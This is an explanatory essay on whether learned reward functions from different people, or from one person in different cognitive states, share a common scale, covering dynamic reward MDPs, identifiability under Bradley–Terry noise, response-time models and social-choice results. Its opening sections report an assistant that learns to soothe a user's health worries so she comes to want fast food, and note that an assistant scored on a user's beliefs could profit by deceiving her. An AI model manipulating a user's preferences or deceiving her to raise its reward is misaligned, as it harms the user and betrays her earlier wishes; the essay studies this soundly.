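# Comparing learned reward functions across people and across one person's changing selves

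## What is a learned reward function, and what would it mean to compare two of them?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step, meaning a situation, the action taken in it and the result. A higher number means a better step. When a task depends on what people want, developers of AI systems usually have a program infer the rule from people's choices, ratings or behaviour. The inferred rule is called a learned reward function, or learned reward for short, and the developers then train the AI system to act in ways that score highly. Numbers learned from different people, or from one person in different states of mind, are often combined in a single calculation. Whether that is valid depends on whether the numbers share a scale, and economists and philosophers have disputed that kind of question about human well-being since at least the 1930s.

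### Two Alices and two housemates

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant can't follow either instruction without going against the other.

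Now suppose that Ruth and Sam share a flat and one assistant. Ruth wants it to refuse orders for fast food and Sam wants it to place them. The problem has the same shape as Alice's, with one action and two conflicting evaluations of it. Carroll and colleagues point out this likeness, and also a complication: what an AI system does can change what a person wants. In their continuation of the story, the developers trained Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health raises satisfaction more than constant encouragement to eat well. So it soothes her, and Alice ends up truly content with her burgers. The Alice of the end approves of what the assistant did, while the Alice of the beginning might have found it horrifying. (An assistant could work on Sam in the same way, so people who share a system are not immune to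 this either.)

Suppose a learning method gives worried Alice a value of 8 for a refusal and −8 for an order, and gives later Alice −5 for a refusal and 5 for an order. An assistant that adds the two evaluations gets 3 for refusing and −3 for ordering, so it refuses. If later Alice's numbers are doubled to −10 and 10, she still wants the burger and would still make the same choice, but the totals become −2 for refusing and 2 for ordering, so the assistant places the order. The assistant's decision therefore depends on how the scales of the two evaluations compare, even though nothing about either Alice has changed. How far people's choices can rule out such a doubling is a separate question about measurement.

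### Cognitive states and selves

The two Alices may differ without any change in preference, strictly speaking. Alice may have come to believe that her illness was less serious, or she may be tired or hungry. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the term "cognitive state," written θ (theta), for everything inside a person at a given time that affects how they evaluate outcomes: preferences, values, beliefs, and moods. A "self" is one person in one cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues concede that the word "self" is vague and arguably misleading, but their argument assumes no theory of personal identity and doesn't require Alice to be literally two persons.

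The standard model of step-by-step decisions in AI is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that may arise), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. A policy specifies what to do in every state. The usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over all the steps. When a single fixed evaluator assigns the rewards, summing them doesn't require comparing evaluators, but it does assume that value adds up over time, which some philosophers deny.

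Carroll and colleagues extend this model so that the evaluator can change. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or dynamic reward MDP, has five parts, which Alice's case can illustrate:

- a set S of states, such as what is in the fridge and what Alice has just asked for;
- a set Θ of cognitive states, here worried and unworried;
- a set A of actions, such as refusing, ordering or reassuring;
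- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state together, so that reassurance may turn a worried Alice into an unworried one;
- a family of reward functions R_θ(s, a, s′), one for each cognitive state.

Each R_θ covers every step, including steps that happen while Alice is in some other cognitive state. When Alice is worried, she has a view about what the assistant should do on a later evening when she no longer worries, and her original instruction was meant to carry out that view. The model therefore assigns two rewards to the same burger on the same evening and does not specify which should count. This would hardly matter if one policy were best under every reward function in the family. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists, and Alice's seems to be one.

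Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer must still choose which Alice's evaluations to use even if hunger and worry are treated as facts like any others, with θ added to the description of the situation and a single reward function taking it into account. This proposal can mean one of two things. It may mean that each step gets the reward Alice would give it in her cognitive state at that moment. The designer has then chosen the evaluations of the Alice of the moment over those of all the others, which is a substantive choice that needs a defence and is only one of several possible goals. Or the proposal may leave open whose evaluations to use, in which case the original question remains and the notation is less convenient for expressing it.

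The reply seems right for worry about health, but I would not apply it to everything. Alice wants toast before breakfast and not after, and nobody thinks this puts her earlier and later selves in conflict.

Carroll and colleagues largely agree. They think that satiation and changes of belief should generally not count as changes of reward function, provided that the learning method can distinguish them from other changes.

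### Order, gains and levels

Ordinal values represent only an order. If Ruth ranks salad above pasta above burgers, the values 3, 2, 1 represent her ranking, and so do 300, 2, 1. Cardinal values also represent the relative size of differences, so we can ask whether Ruth's step from burgers to pasta is bigger than her step from pasta to salad. The unit and starting point of cardinal values are still arbitrary. Multiplying all of Ruth's values by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each, which is called a positive affine transformation, doesn't change the ratios between her differences.

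Temperature works this way. Suppose a kitchen thermometer marked in Celsius goes from 15 to 25 during the morning, while a bedroom thermometer marked in Fahrenheit goes from 60 to 75. The kitchen has warmed by 18 degrees Fahrenheit to the bedroom's 15, and is now warmer, at 77 to 75, even though the bedroom's figures are higher and rose more. Without the scale labels, we could not tell from the readings which room was warmer or which had warmed more, though each thermometer would still be a good guide to its own room. We could easily solve this by carrying one thermometer into the other room. Whether anything could do the same job for two people, or two selves, is disputed.

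The example contains two separate questions. Which room warmed up more is a question about units, like whether Ruth gains more from a refusal than Sam loses by it. Which room is warmer is a question about levels, like whether Ruth is better off than Sam. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. The choice of dinner may matter more to Ruth even if she is cheerful and Sam is miserable whatever they eat.

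Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or welfare into one ranking, has an exact way to state which comparisons a set of numbers supports. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, one first specifies which changes to the numbers lose no information. A comparison is meaningful if it comes out the same after every such change. In the table, W is one evaluator's values, the multiplier a is always positive, and a subscript i marks a quantity that may differ between evaluators.

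| Assumption | Changes that lose no information | What one may compare across evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal values, no comparability | Any order-preserving change, separately for each evaluator | Nothing |
| Cardinal values, no comparability | W_i becomes a_i·W_i + b_i | Nothing |
| Ordinal values, level comparability | One order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Who is better off, though not by how much |
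| Cardinal values, unit comparability | W_i becomes a·W_i + b_i | Gains and losses |
| Cardinal values, full comparability | W_i becomes a·W_i + b | Gains, losses and levels |

Under the second row, we can double later Alice's numbers alone, because each evaluator has a separate multiplier. Under the fourth row, we must also double worried Alice's numbers, so the totals become 6 and −6 and the refusal stands.

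Comparability may also be partial. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) proposes a model in which some pairs of "psychophysical states" have a definite ranking and others have none. He argues that the model fits people's intuitions about comparing different people and about comparing one person at different times. Under such a model, we could confidently say that a starving Sam is worse off than a mildly bored Ruth, but be unable to rank closer cases.

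### Whether the numbers measure what matters

Even if everyone agreed that Ruth's numbers and Sam's were in the same units and started from the same zero, the numbers might still record cravings, habits, or whatever each of them was willing to click on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a common scale that treats everyone's most preferred outcome as equally good for them and everyone's least preferred outcome as equally bad. On that scale, a person of modest tastes who is happy with cheap food counts as exactly as well off as someone whom only caviar will satisfy. This comparison is well defined, but it is far from obvious that a fair decision should rest on it.

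For an AI system, the corresponding notion is its normative goal, which is what the system ought to aim at, as opposed to what the feedback it received happens to reward. A learned reward tracks a normative goal when, in the situations the system will meet, the highest-scoring actions are the ones it ought to take. People disagree about what the goal should be. Carroll and colleagues cite a list of candidates from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, which includes a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have if well informed, their well-being, and their values. Following Alice's instructions may well lead to a different dinner than promoting her well-being would. The dynamic reward MDP is compatible with any of these targets, so a designer cannot choose between them using the MDP alone.

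Tracking can therefore fail in more than one way. The method may measure worried Alice wrongly, for instance by treating a passing fright as a settled wish. Or it may measure both Alices correctly, but the designer may then combine their numbers in a way that gives one of them too much weight. Measuring each Alice better would help with the first problem, but not necessarily the second.

### The learned reward and the "true" one

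Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in a given cognitive state as whatever a state-of-the-art learning method would output if it were used to learn how the person would currently evaluate every possible step. They do not start by assuming that the person has a true reward function that the learned one estimates. If the method were used on the same person twice, eighty years apart, the outputs would almost certainly differ.

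One reason Carroll and colleagues tie their definition to cognitive states is that the outputs of existing methods mix preference with error, mood and belief. These methods typically assume that people know all the relevant facts and choose better options more often than worse ones, with only random slips. Real feedback does not fit these assumptions. Clicks taken at face value will imply that people want clickbait, and a weak chess player's moves may imply that he is trying to lose. Someone who swore off doughnuts and then ate one will appear to have wanted it all along.

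Carroll and colleagues see two possible routes to a true reward function and doubt both. One is to infer what a person really wants from their flawed feedback. This requires a correct model of human error, and they cite results showing that such a model cannot, in general, be learned from behaviour. They also cite attempts to learn errors and rewards together, which ran into difficulty even under favourable assumptions. The other route is to collect feedback from the person in a condition where it needs no correction, but no one will be able to put Alice in that condition. Philosophers call someone in it an ideal observer, who is fully informed, impartial and calm, and one of them, Roderick Firth, even required omniscience.

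These are better reasons to think that we can't find the true function than to think that it doesn't exist. An impossibility result about the general case also leaves room for decent approximations in particular cases. Carroll and colleagues allow for this, and base their pessimism on the lack of any convincing proposal that would work at scale. Their deeper doubt is about what "true reward function" would refer to. A single function for the whole of Alice's life would have to contain the correct trade-off between worried Alice and later Alice, and there may be no uniquely correct trade-off. Perhaps each cognitive state has its own true reward function, and there is no true function that covers them all.

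Under this definition, the number of selves depends partly on the method used to learn the reward functions. If Alice changed her mind only because she read a false report that her illness had cleared up, a crude method would produce two reward functions, while a method that could separate what she believes from what she wants would produce one reward function and a mistaken belief. There would then be no second evaluator to compare with the first, so some apparent conflicts between selves may disappear as methods improve. Even then, as Carroll and colleagues observe, the designer must decide which beliefs to use when scoring the assistant's actions. An assistant scored by Alice's actual beliefs could raise its score by deceiving her, so the designer may prefer to score it by what she would think if she knew the facts.

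If a real difference remains between what the two Alices want, even a perfect method would not make their numbers comparable. It could measure exactly how much worse worried Alice finds one burger than two missed walks, and do the same for later Alice, but each measurement would be in that self's own units.

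## How much do a person's choices reveal about the size of their values?

A person's choices show which option she prefers and, with some assumptions, how one difference in value compares with another for her. They don't fix the unit or the zero point of her value scale. This is true even if she chooses between gambles with perfect consistency, and it is also true of the inconsistent choices that developers usually use to train reward functions.

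### Gambles

Suppose Ruth prefers salad to pasta and pasta to burgers. She can have either pasta for certain or a ticket that gives her salad with probability p and burgers otherwise. If p is close to 0, she takes the pasta, and if p is close to 1, she takes the ticket. Somewhere in between she is indifferent, say at p = 0.7. If we set the value of burgers to 0 and the value of salad to 1, the ticket is worth 0.7 on average, so pasta must also be worth 0.7. The difference in value between burgers and pasta is then more than twice the difference between pasta and salad.

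John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that this works for anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few conditions. The person can rank any two gambles, and her rankings never form a circle. She has a point of indifference, like Ruth's, whenever she ranks one option between two others. If she prefers one gamble to another, she still does when the same third gamble is mixed into both in the same proportion. Her choices then maximise the expected value of some set of numbers assigned to the outcomes, and any other set that represents her choices this way is a positive affine transformation of the first.

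Such a transformation makes no difference because it changes the average value of every gamble in the same way as the single values, so the ranking stays the same. With burgers at 20 and salad at 120, pasta gets 90 and Ruth chooses exactly as before. Sam's choices yield a scale from 0 to 1 in the same way, with burgers at the top, but nothing in either set of choices shows whether Ruth's distance from 0 to 1 is as large as Sam's. (There is also a question about what the 0.7 measures. Ruth may be fond of pasta, or she may just dislike gambling.)

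Choices determine learned rewards even less precisely, because these rewards attach numbers to single steps as well as to whole courses of events. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much less in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They describe a change called potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each situation s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Here γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole course of events, the added terms cancel except for the one belonging to the starting situation.

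For example, suppose the assistant buys a salad on Monday and Ruth eats it on Tuesday. A learned reward may assign 4 to the purchase and 0 to the meal, or 0 to the purchase and 4 to the meal. Ignoring the discount, the total is the same. Skalse and colleagues proved that choices between gambles over whole courses of events do not determine how reward is shifted between steps in this way (shaping), the reward's positive multiplier, or the rewards for steps that can never occur. So comparing Ruth's reward for one step with Sam's reward for the same step would be risky, even if someone had settled how to compare their totals.

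### Noisy choices

Training data for AI systems rarely contain gambles. More often a person sees two answers and picks the better one, and doesn't always pick the same one when asked again. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the values of the two options, and β is a positive number that measures how closely choices follow values. When β is near 0 the person might as well toss a coin, and when β is very large she almost always picks the better option. Many papers use the "temperature," which is 1/β. Rearranging the formula gives the logarithm of the odds:

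ln(P(a over b) / P(b over a)) = β(r(a) − r(b))

If we add the same constant to r(a) and r(b), it cancels, so choices don't determine the zero point. If we double r and halve β, the right-hand side doesn't change, so choices don't determine the unit either. They determine only the product of β and the difference in value. So a person who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly will look exactly like a person who cares little but chooses carefully. Repeating the question would measure the product more precisely, but it wouldn't separate β from the difference in value.

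*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which someone labels a pair correctly 90% of the time. If her temperature doubles, her accuracy falls to 75%, as if the two options were half as far apart in reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows that the same ambiguity arises in competitive games. When the players' temperature is unknown, multiplying it and the rewards by the same number explains their behaviour equally well, and assuming the wrong temperature biases the estimated scale of the rewards.

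Developers usually leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models, uses a different convention. Its model describes each person by the weights she puts on several components of reward, and requires the weights to sum to one. Weights and temperature then have unique values, provided that the comparisons are varied enough. But if Ruth came to care twice as much about every component, her weights would stay the same and her estimated temperature would halve. The requirement makes the estimate unique by treating everyone as caring the same amount in total. (Whether a rule of this kind can be justified is a separate question.)

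Even for one person, the comparisons have to connect the options. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that a Bradley–Terry fit to a fixed set of options determines the values up to one additive constant if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of choices leads from any option to any other. If Ruth has compared foods only with foods and films only with films, the values of her foods and films have separate zero points. If she picks salad over burgers every time, no finite difference between their values fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better.

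### Ana and Ben

Suppose an assistant must choose between A and B for two people. Ana picks A over B 90% of the time. With β set to 1, her fitted reward difference is ln 9 = 2.20 in favour of A. Ben picks B over A 60% of the time, which gives a difference of ln 1.5 = 0.41 in favour of B. The sum of their rewards is 1.79 higher for A.

Now suppose β is 1 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben, perhaps because he answers while doing something else. His choices are the same as before, but the difference in value behind them is now 4.05, and the sum favours B by about 1.86. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the choices alone.

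| | Ana's difference, towards A | Ben's difference, towards B | The sum favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 for both | 2.20 | 0.41 | A |
| β = 1 for Ana, 0.1 for Ben | 2.20 | 4.05 | B |

The example doesn't need a tenfold gap in β, because the sum favours B once Ana's β is more than about 5.4 times Ben's. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reports a gap of about that size in data collected by Tavares and colleagues. In their experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing knew the true differences and could measure how steeply each person's choices responded to them. The slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six.

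This doesn't show that people differ sixfold when they compare answers or dinners, because the task was visual and the slopes mix eyesight with effort and attention. But it is hard to see why β should vary much less in more complicated judgements. Also, someone could measure the difference between the bars without asking the participants, which isn't possible for Ana and Ben's values.

The figures for "Ana" and "Ben" could also come from one woman on two evenings. If she is tired on the second evening and her temperature doubles, her fitted difference falls from 2.20 to 1.10, even though A is worth as much to her as before.

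### What unlimited data would leave open

Skalse and colleagues asked what a learning method could find out from unlimited feedback of various kinds. They assume a finite and fully observable environment, and they assume that the feedback really comes from the process that the method takes for granted. Their results, leaving aside steps that cannot occur, include these:

| Feedback | Changes to the reward function that leave the feedback the same |
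|---|---|
| All the best policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Comparisons without noise, of any stretches of behaviour | Positive rescaling at least; in some environments, any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of any stretches of behaviour, with β known | None |
| Choices between gambles over whole courses of events | Positive rescaling, and potential shaping |
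| An exact numerical total for each whole course of events | Potential shaping that keeps every total the same |

Surprisingly, noisy comparisons reveal more about the size of a person's values than perfect ones do. Choices made without error show only how the person ranks the options. If the person errs more often when two options are close in value, the error rate also shows how close they are.

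*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) shows what can go wrong when we know which answers people prefer but not how strongly. Suppose one assistant gives better medical answers and another gives better recipes. Ruth and Sam agree about which answer is better on every question, but Ruth cares more about medicine and Sam more about cooking. The first assistant is then better for Ruth and the second for Sam, even though their comparisons are identical.

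The extra information in noisy choices depends on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Suppose Ruth picks salad over pasta 90% of the time and pasta over burgers 99% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in value between pasta and burgers is 2.09 times the difference between salad and pasta. If her errors follow a normal distribution instead, it is 1.82 times as large.

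The "None" entry in the table depends on β being known in advance, so it does not solve the problem of scale. The zero point comes from an unusual question, whether a step is better than a stretch in which nothing happens. The unit comes from β. With β set to 1, a difference of 1 means that this person chooses the better option 73% of the time. That unit works well for Ruth, but it is defined by Ruth's own inconsistency. If β is unknown, positive rescaling goes back into the table.

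For one person, the missing scale and constant usually do no harm. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of feedback determine the reward function well enough to compute the best policy, as long as the environment stays the same. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when chance is involved. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the missing scale and constant "unproblematic," since they don't affect which behaviour is best. That is right when an assistant maximises only one reward function, but not when it adds up two, as with the two Alices.

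### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann studied a more basic problem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They ask whether an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation could recover both. They prove that any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs what the person does.

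They argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule this out, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program. One rival explanation says that the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be. Another reverses both parts of the sensible explanation, so that Ana hates A and is systematically bad at avoiding it. This adds only a couple of minus signs to the program.

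These results hold only in a programming language where such operations are short. The further claim, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than its rivals, is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of questions. They don't conclude that Ana's wants are unknowable, since people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. To do so, people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

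The Bradley–Terry model assumes that β is positive, which choices can't confirm. If β could be negative, reversing the signs of both β and r would leave every choice probability the same, and Ana might actually hate A. The model rules this out by assuming that people choose what is better for them more often than not, and few would object to that as a general rule. Setting β to the same value for Ana and Ben is also an assumption that their choices can't confirm, but there is much less reason to accept it.

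### Attention and expectations

So far each person has had a single β, but β may vary from one question to the next. Xing points out that a comparison can be hard because the two options are close in value, or because the difference between them is hard to notice. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two diet plans, and one would interact badly with her medicine, but the warning is in small print. She may then pick each plan half the time, and the Bradley–Terry model would treat the plans as equally good.

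In Xing's model, the log-odds for each question are η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value the person would see on careful reflection, β is the attention she gives to this question, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the first answer. Xing proves that choice frequencies alone can't separate the three, because for any proposed values, some set of defaults will reproduce the data. Collecting more choices of the same kind or using a more flexible model won't help.

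Uneven attention can even make the fitted values rank the options wrongly. Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, whose real values are 2, 1 and 0. The person leans slightly towards A over B, just as slightly towards A over C, and five times as strongly towards B over C. She leans towards the better option each time. But when the leanings are small, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry values put B above A, at about 3.3 times the slight leaning to A's 2.7 (with C at 0), because the strong leaning towards B over C raises B's value so much.

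Xing looked for traces of such patterns in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. No single set of scores fitted the votes within sampling error, though the misfit was tiny. The votes came from many people and many prompts, so the misfit may come from that mixture rather than from attention.

Expectations can affect the zero point of a learned reward. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider people who compare short stretches of behaviour and care about what will happen next. A chess player may prefer a stretch that ends with the capture of a queen because she expects it to lead to a win, not because she values queens. Marklund and Van Roy show that a method that allows for such expectations can recover what the person wants even when her expectations are wrong. However, one form of the recovered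 reward is measured relative to the long-run average reward she expects. Suppose Ruth and Sam each get a reward of 3 from an evening at home, measured on the same scale. If Ruth expects an average of 5 and Sam an average of 1, her evening comes out at −2 and his at +2. This doesn't change which evening either of them would choose, but it matters a great deal when working out who is better off.

### Ratings and stated strength

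In the ideal case that Skalse and colleagues analyse, the method is given the exact total reward for each course of events, which settles the scale. Asking people for numerical ratings would do the same only if they all used the rating scale in the same way. Ruth may give 8 to a good dinner and 6 to a poor one, while Sam, with exactly the same values, gives 8 and 2. If each person's rating is their value times a positive number plus a constant, the ratings determine their values only up to a positive affine transformation, with a separate multiplier for each person.

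Stated strengths such as "slightly better" and "much better" raise the same difficulty, because Ruth may use the words for a larger difference than Sam does. We can still learn a good deal about one person from both kinds of feedback. Ruth can say that the medical answer matters more to her than the recipe, which her simple choices between answers would not show. But Sam could exaggerate if he knew the assistant gave more weight to strong feelings.

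### Payments

Money gives people a reason not to exaggerate and a unit for measuring how much they value something. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner who allocates something among several people, such as cuts in household electricity use, and learns each person's costs from pairwise choices. A person's utility is the payment she receives minus her cost. The payments follow a rule from auction theory that ties each person's gain to the total cost for everyone, so with enough questions, nobody can gain much by lying.

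In their main analysis, Landolt and colleagues assume that each person's β is known and set it to 1. But the planner can also estimate β by offering different payments with the two options, because β then multiplies a known difference in money. Suppose Ana becomes indifferent between A and B when B comes with £2, and Ben becomes indifferent when A comes with £5. At indifference the log-odds are zero whatever β is, so these amounts don't depend on how consistently each person chooses. Ana values A £2 more than B, and Ben values B £5 more than A, so the sum favours B by £3.

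This adds the assumption that a pound is worth the same to both of them. If Ben is rich and Ana is poor, his £5 may be a smaller sacrifice than her £2. The amounts may also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they care more about the difference between the options, and several recent methods use this. In Xing's data on the rotated bars, the average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they were furthest apart. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried more information about the size, but still only 0.035 bits.

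The usual theory behind these methods is the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person comparing two options accumulates evidence over time. The running total fluctuates randomly but drifts towards the better option at a speed v, equal to the difference in value. She chooses when the total reaches a boundary, at b for one option or −b for the other. The probability of each choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula with 2b in place of β. A cautious person waits for more evidence, so her b is larger and her choices are more consistent.

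Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times together can recover the average difference in value in a population, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. Choices alone can't do this. The proof allows people's values to differ but assumes that everyone shares one boundary, which Echenique and colleagues call "tantamount to assuming a common temperature". *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) goes further and fixes the boundaries at ±1/2 for every type of person.

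When people's boundaries differ, Echenique and colleagues' basic estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the population rather than the average. The error is small if the boundaries are close together. If they differ between known groups, such as people using different interfaces, researchers can estimate a boundary for each group. Echenique and colleagues can also correct for reading time if it adds a fixed delay before people start weighing the options, but they leave delays that vary from person to person for future work.

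With many answers from each person, one could estimate each boundary separately. We can estimate the product b·v from the choices, then use the average response time, which in this model is (b/v)·tanh(b·v), to find the ratio b/v and solve for b and v. Suppose Ana takes 40 seconds on average and Ben takes 1 second. Her difference is then 0.15 and his is 0.20, so the sum favours B. If they had taken equally long, her difference would have been almost five times his.

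But this calculation measures v and b relative to the random movement in the evidence, whose size the model sets to 1 for everyone. If that movement is half as large for Ben, a drift and boundary half as large would produce exactly the same choices in the same times. His difference would then be 0.10, and the sum would favour A.

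## Which collective decisions need which kind of comparison?

A person's choices don't determine the unit or the zero point of her values. How much this matters depends on the rule that turns several people's values into one decision. Adding up gains and losses requires a common unit, while favouring whoever is worst off requires comparing levels to identify that person. Voting requires neither, but it has other drawbacks. Social choice theorists have proved many results about which rules need which comparisons. Because their mathematics treats each evaluator as a list of numbers, these results apply to the two Alices as well as to two housemates.

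### Changing the numbers to test a rule

Suppose Ruth and Sam must choose between two weekly meal plans, X and Y. Ruth values X at 10 and Y at 4, while Sam values X at 2 and Y at 6. If their assistant adds the values, X wins 12 to 10. If it picks the plan with the higher minimum value, Y wins 4 to 2.

We can now change the numbers and see which decisions survive.

| Change | X (Ruth, Sam) | Y (Ruth, Sam) | Higher sum | Higher minimum |
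|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 2 | 4, 6 | X | Y |
| Double Sam's values | 10, 4 | 4, 12 | Y | Tie |
| Add 10 to Sam's values | 10, 12 | 4, 16 | X | X |
| Take the logarithm of every value | 1.00, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.78 | Y | Y |

Doubling Sam's values gives Y the higher total. Adding 10 to his original values instead raises both totals equally, so X still has the higher total, but Ruth is now worse off than Sam under either plan, so the worst-off rule switches to X, which she prefers. Taking logarithms of all four original values preserves their order, so the worst-off rule still picks Y. But it shrinks the gap between Ruth's values relative to the gap between Sam's, which gives Y the higher total.

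Amartya Sen made this kind of test into a general method in 1970 by requiring the collective ranking to stay the same under every change that loses no information. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, call such a requirement an invariance axiom. The fewer comparisons we accept as meaningful, the more changes must leave the ranking the same. The table below lists the earlier assumptions in the same notation, with a rule that passes the test under each.

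| Assumption | Changes that must not affect the ranking | A rule that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal values, no comparability | Any order-preserving change, separately for each person | One fixed person decides |
| Cardinal values, no comparability | W_i becomes a_i·W_i + b_i | One fixed person decides |
| Ordinal values, level comparability | One order-preserving change, the same for everyone | The highest minimum |
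| Cardinal values, unit comparability | W_i becomes a·W_i + b_i | The highest sum |
| Cardinal values, full comparability | W_i becomes a·W_i + b | The highest sum, with ties going to the higher minimum |

If everyone's values share only a fixed zero, a rule can count how many people fall below it, as simple measures of poverty do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this "head-count" rule among those that escape Arrow's theorem, but describes it as less compelling than maximizing the sum or the minimum.

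### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 explains why the table has a dictator in its top row. Arrow assumed that values represent only an order and that nobody can compare them across people. He then asked for a rule that meets these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works whatever values people have.
- Ordering: the collective ranking covers every pair of options and never forms a circle.
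- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two options depends only on people's values for those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences always settle the ranking.

No rule meets them all when there are three or more options. Majority voting, for example, fails the ordering condition, as Condorcet showed in 1785. If one voter ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

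The reason for the theorem is easiest to see with two people. Suppose a new plan has exactly the same value as X for Ruth and for Sam. A slightly different Pareto condition makes it tie with X, so it must rank against Y just as X does. By independence, it would still do so if we changed everybody's values for X. The names of the plans therefore can't matter, and neither can anything else about them, such as who pays for the food, unless it affects the values. (d’Aspremont and Gevers give the full proof.)

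If the values represent only an order, a rule for ranking two plans can depend only on who prefers which. Suppose Ruth prefers X to Y and Sam prefers Y to X. If the rule treats this as a tie, it must treat every such disagreement as a tie. Now add a plan Z that both of them prefer to X, though Sam still likes Y best. Ruth and Sam also disagree about Z and Y, so those plans tie as well. X and Z must then tie too, even though both people prefer Z. The rule therefore can't treat disagreements as ties and has to follow one person's preference. If it follows Ruth's here, it must follow hers on every pair, which makes her a dictator.

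For larger groups, the proof uses Condorcet's circle. Any group that always gets its way against everyone else can be split in two. Suppose the first part ranks the plans X, Y, Z, the second part ranks them Y, Z, X, and everyone outside the group ranks them Z, X, Y. The whole group prefers Y to Z, so Y ranks above Z. If Y also ranks above X, the second part has prevailed alone. Otherwise X ranks at least as high as Y, so X ranks above Z, and the first part has prevailed alone. Either way, a smaller group can get its way against everyone else, and repeating the argument leaves one person.

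### Why cardinal values don't help on their own

Ruth's choices between gambles can reveal the relative sizes of the differences between her values, which Arrow's framework left out. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when this information is added for each person, as long as each person keeps a separate unit and zero point.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain this briefly in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. By independence, the ranking of X and Y may depend only on two numbers from each person. If we can multiply a person's values by any positive number and add any constant, we can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, if we multiply Ruth's values by 16 and subtract 60, her 10 and 4 become 100 and 4. The gap grows from 6 to 96, but we lose no information. To compare the sizes of her differences, we would need a third option,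 which independence excludes.

d’Aspremont and Gevers show that a common starting point doesn't help either if each person still has a separate unit and the starting point itself can move. So values estimated from gambles, however accurately, leave a designer in the same position as Arrow. The designer must either compare people or give up one of the other conditions.

### Adding gains and losses

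Now suppose that everyone's values share a unit but not a starting point. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that the only acceptable rule is then to add the values. Besides independence, they assume anonymity, meaning that the ranking stays the same if people swap values. They also assume strong Pareto, meaning that an option ranks higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Their proof adapts John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty, and it's short enough to try on Ruth and Sam.

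Suppose a plan X′ is like X except that Ruth values it at 8 rather than 10. Ruth and Sam then value X′ at 8 and 2, and Y at 4 and 6, so both plans total 10. Anonymity lets us swap the values in X′, which gives Ruth 2 and Sam 8. Unit comparability lets us subtract a different constant from each person's values, so we subtract 2 from Ruth's and 6 from Sam's, leaving 0 and 2 for X′ and 2 and 0 for Y. The plans now differ only in who gets the 2, so they tie. X is better than X′ for Ruth and no worse for Sam, so X ranks above X′ and therefore above Y. With more people, we may need to repeat these steps several times.

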